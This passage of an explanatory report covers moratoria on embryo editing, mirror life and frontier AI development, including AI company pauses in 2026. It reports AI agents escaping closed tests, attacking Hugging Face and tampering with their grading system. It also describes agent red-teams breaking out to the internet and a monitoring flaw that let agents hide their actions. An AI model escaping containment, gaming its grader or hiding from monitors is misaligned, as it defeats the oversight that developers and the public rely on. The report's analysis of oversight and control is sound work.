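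An edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells, so a biopsy of a few cells could look normal while others carried a harmful change. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, cite this problem, unintended changes elsewhere in the genome, and the risk of eugenics and greater inequality. They ask for a halt of at least ten years, and also for one that lasts until there are sound ethical and legal rules. Those rules might take longer than ten years, so the figure is better read as a minimum than as a start date for editing.

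The organisations that signed the 2025 statement gave up little, because most of those agreeing to the moratorium would not have to stop any work of their own. They represent companies and researchers who treat existing patients. Another scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in their products, which gives them an interest in a moratorium but doesn't make them wrong about the risks.

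Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Another American company, Manhattan Genomics, is pursuing the same goal, and Bootstrap Bio has also said that it wants to edit embryos. Preventive has said it will not attempt a pregnancy unless its research shows that editing is safe. In November 2025, the three organisations responded to such "commercial efforts", without naming a company, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*. They rejected the claim that "the technology is ready", saying that nobody had shown that it worked without harmful effects.

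Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* describes the practice as banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the world. The American ban is a provision in Congress's yearly spending laws that, since 2015, has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider any application to implant an edited embryo. It blocks legal trials in the United States, but Congress has to renew it each year, and it cannot stop a company from working in a country without such a rule.

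### A warning about organisms nobody has built

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have right-handed proteins and left-handed DNA. In principle it could live and reproduce like an ordinary bacterium, but many of the proteins that other organisms use to recognise and destroy bacteria would not fit its molecules.

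On 12 December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in which 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the reasoning. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that such organisms might spread around the world, kill people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. The immune system might fail to detect them, and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect them.

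Two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that some signatories had spent years working towards the technology. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had a grant to study how to build a mirror cell, and stopped that work when she understood the danger. Craig Venter and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, both leaders in building simple or synthetic cells, also signed. The group estimated that someone could build mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, and quotes Szostak as saying it could happen sooner if only a few of the steps prove difficult.

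The signatories asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders to make clear that they would not pay for it. They did not want to restrict the short mirror-image proteins that chemists already make, which cannot reproduce and can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee, which can only advise governments, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The US policy of July 2026 has more practical force because it makes dangerous gain-of-function research ineligible for federal money. According to a footnote, such research "includes creation of mirror organisms". The policy still allows purely computational research, unless it involves people or institutions that the government considers a security concern. It also does not forbid private companies to build mirror organisms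 with their own money.

### Doubts about the mirror-life warning

The scientists could not test the danger without building the organism, so their case depends on what biologists know about its parts. Nobody disputes that many immune proteins depend on the handedness of what they bind, but it is much less clear how well a mirror bacterium would grow. Most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, so it might starve or compete badly, as Bernard Davis predicted for gene-spliced bacteria in the 1970s. But according to the technical report, some common nutrients have no handedness, and an organism with few natural enemies might spread even if it grew slowly.

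The comparison with the 1970s supports both sides. Fears about gene splicing proved groundless, but biologists could learn that partly through experiments. If a mirror bacterium could escape the immune system and its natural enemies, a single accident might be impossible to reverse, and it would be hard to follow the usual method of starting carefully and relaxing the rules later. McCarty and Moorhouse conclude that although the risks are uncertain, it is best not to find out how serious they are.

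Other scientists think the warning came too early. The biochemist Andrew Ellington compared a ban at this stage to banning the transistor out of fear of the cybercrime it would make possible decades later. His comparison exaggerates what the signatories ask people to give up, because the transistor had many uses that nothing else could replace, whereas chemists can make mirror molecules for medicine without a living mirror cell. But it does show that a mistaken ban could give up benefits nobody can foresee, since nobody in 1947 could have listed what the transistor would be good for.

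A more practical dispute is over where to set the limit. Cells make proteins with a large molecular machine called a ribosome. A mirror version could produce mirror-image drugs more cheaply, but would also be an important step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou has made some of the parts. Some scientists want to stop before anyone completes a mirror ribosome, because by then most of the hard work of making a mirror cell would be done. Supporters of building one reply that a ribosome cannot reproduce by itself, and that governments could draw the line closer to a living cell. An early limit will prevent useful research, but a late one will depend on the restraint of people who already have nearly everything they need to make a mirror cell.

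### Grants, prison and walking away

These efforts relied on different kinds of power. The US government could stop flu research within days because it paid for most of it, and it could check what its grantees did. But it lacks this control over private laboratories and most foreign ones. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous research by American organisations would require new laws. A government that controls funds can also easily stop too much. The tuberculosis researchers lost their grants because an official decided that their projects fitted a definition, and they had no customers or investors to turn to while they contested the decision.

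Criminal law applies even to people who don't need grants, so China could imprison He Jiankui wherever his money came from. The threat of prison probably also deters doctors more than the disapproval of other scientists does. But the court acted only after the children had been born, and no punishment could undo their edits. Companies can also choose where to work, so a ban in most countries may just move the first legal trial to a country without one. The norm against embryo editing held best when the only people able to do it were university scientists who cared what their colleagues thought. It has less influence over investors who expect to profit if public opinion changes.

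The scientists who gave up work on mirror cells could stop without a funder or a court intervening, because they controlled their own experiments and had no product to lose. They have kept to their decision since 2024, but it has hardly been tested. If a mirror cell was at least ten years away, nobody could have built one by 2026 even if they had continued. Their restraint may already have slowed the early steps, since some of the most capable laboratories no longer work on them. The harder test will come if better tools let a small group build a mirror cell, because the scientists who promised not to may by then be a small share of those who could.

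## Public calls to pause or slow AI, 2017–2026

People who call for slower AI are asking companies to hold back products that hundreds of millions of people already use and that rivals improve every few months, whereas the biologists who gave up work on mirror cells had no products to sell. For years most of the callers were academics and campaigners. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies joined them, but they wanted everyone to slow down together, which required help from reluctant governments.

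### From principles to a six-month pause

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk. One principle was that research teams should cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. Another covered recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, which then do the same. Systems designed for this "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

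The principles did not ask anyone to stop anything, so nobody had to refuse. The signatories did not define the strict measures or appoint anyone to check them. They had no equivalent of the NIH, which had turned the biologists' statement into conditions for funding, so a company could sign and carry on as before.

The institute next made a much more specific request in an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Musk and eventually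 more than 30,000 others, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. In April Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. If Altman was right about OpenAI's plans, a six-month pause would have set OpenAI back little and the companies trying to catch up with it much more, so those companies had a reason to refuse whatever they thought of the danger.

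In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing it did not require them to change anything they were doing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

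Amodei is probably right about much of the laboratory research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. But the 2023 letter also proposed using the pause to write common rules and set up independent audits, which did not require a dangerous model to experiment on. His own 2026 proposals depend on similar institutions, and it would have been useful to have them ready. The better objection to the letter is that companies and governments could have built these institutions without stopping any training.

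### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and much stronger statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work. The ban was to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 800 people signed at the launch, including Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The signatories did not say which governments should impose the ban, and no government imposed one.

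The two conditions closely resemble those that the organisers of the 2015 gene-editing summit set for creating edited children, and the second is just as hard to measure. The request also left companies free to keep improving their existing models, so someone would have to judge when a model was getting too close to superintelligence. A company that disagreed could deny that it was building superintelligence.

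### Asking for the means to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. It gave few details, but said that the leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. He had some grounds for doubt, since Anthropic had weakened its own safety commitments earlier in the year and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune (2026)). But a company can think it useless to stop alone and still want everyone to stop.

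In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier is the most capable models built so far, and pacing it means slowing the growth of their abilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, Sutskever, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

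The letter's signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to use it. They argued that no company or country would slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. This made the letter easy to sign, even for people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed. Policy analysts Fist and Khan report that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support. In his comment on the letter, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another company, said he would like laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

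By September some signatories were asking for more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards (Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*).

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. An incident in July had also alarmed him. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a closed test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading their work. They did little damage,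 but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors in the United States already work inside banks in a similar way.
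2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that the other side complies.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of the second step. If a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before taking it further.

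Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The other two steps depend on it, because companies that agree to slow down need a way to know that their rivals are doing the same.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That promise mattered more than the general statements of support because outsiders could check whether he kept it. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that the companies have since let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect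 trade secrets. Inspectors who see enough to be useful also see what the owner wants to hide, a problem that was harder for the negotiators of 1946.

### The replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected new rules two days after the essay appeared. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his government already had great power over the companies. Vice President Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

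The Chinese government objected to a different part of the essay, Amodei's call to keep restricting China's access to advanced AI technology. Its foreign ministry rejected attempts to hold back the country's development and called for international cooperation. The state-backed Global Times accused him of a "Cold War" mentality, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Neither government, then, cited the danger of AI as a reason to slow its own companies.

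The United States and China did agree to talk. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on what it called super intelligence. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers, but it does not commit either country to slowing AI development.

That autumn Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Amodei welcomed it but said that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*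 (2026)).

### A common limit on capability

An agreement to slow down needs a way to measure each company's progress. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He asked developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

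Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next and drop the minus sign. The average over a long text is the log-perplexity, and a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity converts that average back into a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

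Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026) gives the values OpenAI released. The last two columns follow from those values if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or ability | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
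| Regularly solving hard mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| New abilities that Pachocki expects but cannot describe | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki argues that perplexity is hard to fake because, although companies can train a model for a particular test, it is much harder to make a model predict text better without making it more capable. He did not say where the first limit should be (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). The range in the last row is a forecast, and he did not propose it as a limit.

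Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from one company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models give a passage the same total score of 100. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0, while one that divides it into 125 has 0.8 and looks far more advanced. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this error, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026).

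Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what companies do after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later training can teach the model to reason step by step, which makes it more capable without improving its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore shift the competition to later training, much as the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but the companies would have to agree on each one.

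### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded Pachocki's idea by proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

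They think that even a system that shared human values could escape control if people could no longer understand it, whereas the usual worry is about badly behaved AI. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, and they gave governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes.

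Amodei had published a second essay a few hours earlier, and he wanted the limits in law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined five principles for Congress:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
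3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model may not help to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend.
5. The government can block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth principle, the most original, would make companies wait before using a new model to build a better one. With a 90-day wait, a company that finished a model on 1 March could sell it and test its safety straight away, but its researchers could not use it to develop the next model until 30 May. This would leave people in charge of each new generation for a few months longer and give them time to find a fault before the model passed it on to its successor. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself and had postponed the pretraining of its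 next model by at least six weeks.

A regulator would have to decide what counts as helping. Amodei notes that AI companies have used AI for years to write routine code and filter data, and he wants to draw the line somewhere between those uses and a model that builds its successor alone. An evaluator inside the company could see which model the researchers were using, so the wait should be easier to check than a general promise to be careful.

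### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI: Pacing 2.0*). Their victory made AI legislation more likely to reach a vote. Some lawmakers want a Senate committee devoted to AI policy, and several bills to slow or pause AI are circulating. One, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by saying that laws were better than blog posts (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

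Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. The politics no longer follow party lines neatly, since Bannon and Sanders both attended a September meeting about keeping AI under human control. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's ideas had been received coolly outside his company. The elections gave supporters of a slowdown more chances to propose a law and gave Congress more power to question the companies, but Trump, who had refused the supporters in September, remained in office.

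### Who would gain from a slowdown

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of its competitors, which gave it an obvious interest in a slowdown.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* goes further and argues that the rules themselves would protect large companies, because Anthropic can afford auditors and lawyers while a new competitor might not survive the expense. It also questions whether the evaluators would be independent. It claims that METR, the non-profit Amodei named as an example, has a funder with family ties to Anthropic's founders, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to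 be another evaluator.

Amodei answers some of this in his second essay. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and asks that the government be able to block Anthropic's own models. He also wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

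The worry about newcomers is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on whom the law covers. Rules that covered only frontier models would apply to companies that already spend enormous sums on training, so an audit would add little to their costs. The same rules could do real harm if Congress extended them to small developers or to models that anyone may download. The doubts about the evaluators are a reason for the government to choose and pay them, whether or not the claims about METR and Accenture are true.

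It is hard to infer much about Anthropic's motives from what it has given up so far. Its shares rose about 8% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)), so the delay did not visibly hurt it with investors, though other AI shares were also moving. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 wanted rules partly because they feared lawsuits, but the rules were still reasonable. Amodei's principles can likewise be judged by what they would require of Anthropic and its rivals.

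### Agreements between competitors

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might treat an agreement to slow AI development the same way, in which case a safety justification would probably not save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but they would then lose the assurance that their rivals would slow down too, which made a joint slowdown attractive.

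Antitrust law is a serious problem for OpenAI's proposals, which rely on laboratories agreeing to limit what they develop. The second step of Amodei's September plan had the same problem, and he suggested that the government mediate or waive the antitrust rules. His November plan largely avoids it, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. Antitrust law therefore affects how companies can slow down, and it gives them a good reason to want Congress involved.

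### China and the cost of delay

Trump's main argument against strict rules is that China would catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can slow its own companies and keep its lead if it also slows China. He would block shipments of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect American models from theft. He also wants to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. He backs three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on chips and equipment.

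The time this would gain depends on how far behind China is, and later estimates range from a few months to more than a year. Tighter restrictions also make the third step of his September plan harder. He was asking the US government to tighten the restrictions that Beijing had already named as its objection to his approach, while also seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. The United States could offer to relax the restrictions in return for an agreement it could verify, but it would then give up the advantage that was supposed to make waiting safe.

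A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new treatment would save a million people a year, a three-month delay would mean about 250,000 more deaths. His waiting period would reduce this toll somewhat, because doctors and scientists could use each new model at once and would wait only for its successors. But he has not estimated how much the extra time would lower the risk of a catastrophe, and without that estimate nobody can say whether three months is too long or far too short.

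### Whether the plans do enough

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the plans are much too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's estimates of how long each measure would delay AI that can match the best people at all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
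|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60–90 days, for every company | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| A wait of 14 days, by Anthropic alone | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle values from a model with wide uncertainty. The first row also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The second event moves further than the first because more generations of AI models come before it, and each is delayed. In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since its researchers keep working on better methods during the delay. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

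He would prefer a limit on the computing power companies may devote to AI research and a pause as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China it was serious and negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. Amodei thinks another year or two could make a great difference, and that with the right choices the risks can be "very small". Lifland does not believe researchers are that close, even with AI helping them. If he is right, the United States' lead over China is too short to provide the time needed, and it would need an agreement with China.

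Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. thezvi asks him whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Only the first reason would disappear if China stopped too, so his answer would show whether he opposes any pause or only a unilateral one.

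## Pauses AI companies imposed on themselves, 2018–2026

Amodei calls a general pause infeasible, but his company and OpenAI each stopped some of their own work in 2026. Like the biologists who suspended gene splicing in 1974, the companies needed nobody's permission. The biologists had little to gain from breaking their pause, because they could not have published the results. But an AI company can profit from a model without revealing when it trained the model, so outsiders learn little from the announcement of a pause unless they also know what work continued, who could check, and who decided that the pause was over.

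### Promises for a later day

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, could become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

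In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The clause addressed competitive pressure directly, because a leader can slow down with less risk of being overtaken if its nearest rival joins it. But OpenAI reserved the right to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and few companies would readily conclude that a competitor is both ahead of them and worthy of their help. OpenAI is not known to have ever used the clause.

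In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the smallest of four versions immediately, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could verify the delay by checking whether the model was available to download. By August, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and released a copy of similar size, so further waiting could achieve little. OpenAI delayed only the release of GPT-2. It kept building larger models and presented GPT-3 in 2020.

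Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 covered training as well as release. The company would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make biological weapons, and sort them into safety levels, each with required precautions. If it could not meet the precautions for the next level, it would pause training more capable models until it could. Other leading companies followed with similar policies, all voluntary, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

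Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise by May 2025, when Obsolete wrote about the policy. In 2023 it had committed to defining the fourth safety level, including early-warning tests for it, by the time a model reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without detailed early-warning tests for the fourth. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company's main list of changes did not mention the dropped promise, and the change was visible only in a linked document comparing the two texts.

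In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and gave up its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It would now hold back a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, and only until it lost that lead or could argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe was contained. Kaplan justified the change at the time by saying that it helps nobody for one company to stop while its competitors carry on.

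That reasoning makes sense if the competitors are less careful, but it cancels the promise when people would most need it. In a close race, companies are most tempted to neglect safety, and Anthropic has no significant lead. Under the 2023 policy, whether work stopped depended on how dangerous a model was and how good the safeguards were. Since February 2026 it has also depended on how well OpenAI and Google are doing.

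The new policy relies more on regular risk reports and a roadmap of dated goals. One goal was for Anthropic to match or outdo the hundreds of people outside the company to whom it offers rewards for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Outsiders can hold a company to a date more easily than to a vague intention, but Anthropic graded the result itself and can modify its goals if it records the change.

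Amodei made a looser promise in November 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out.

### What stopped in 2026

In 2026 several companies discovered that their AI agents had escaped from closed tests or training runs and, in some cases, broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents prompted several of the pauses below. Some of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

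| Company and start | What stopped | For how long | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training tasks and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Other training |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and most internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests using AI agents |
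| OpenAI, 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Training of frontier models, from 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Other research; new releases on 9 November |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | Safety research with the new model; all research with older ones |

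The 14-day wait ends by the calendar. In the other cases, the company that stopped also decided when it was ready to start again.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, calls for a developer to pause if its model fails a test for dangerous abilities and to notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The simplest version of the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In 2026 the companies did not try even this version. Each stopped by itself, leaving its rivals free to use the time to catch up.

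### OpenAI's eleven days

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell whether the pause was still in effect.

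OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in its software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's source code had included a fix since February, but nobody had released a new version because nobody knew the flaw was a security risk. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and barred internet access before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

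OpenAI gave a more detailed account of this pause than of its August one, and the fix to Brotli helped everyone who uses it. Still, the public had only OpenAI's word that 11 days of repairs were enough. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. On 22 October they disclosed several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

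OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to observe, because customers can see whether a product is on sale. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). But the escapes of 2026 happened during tests and training. Withholding a model protects customers and keeps it from criminals, but does not reduce the risk that it will escape from its developer.

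### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic had also held back a finished product, its Mythos model. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The blog also reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, even though the company was withholding it.

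The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November came at an earlier stage of development. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. It had also delayed using one frontier model throughout the company and had recently paused the general release of new ones (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

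Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the delay. Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run models, had already moved to security, monitoring and alignment, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic did not say how many of these were serious, so the figure is evidence of effort but not of how much danger the company removed.

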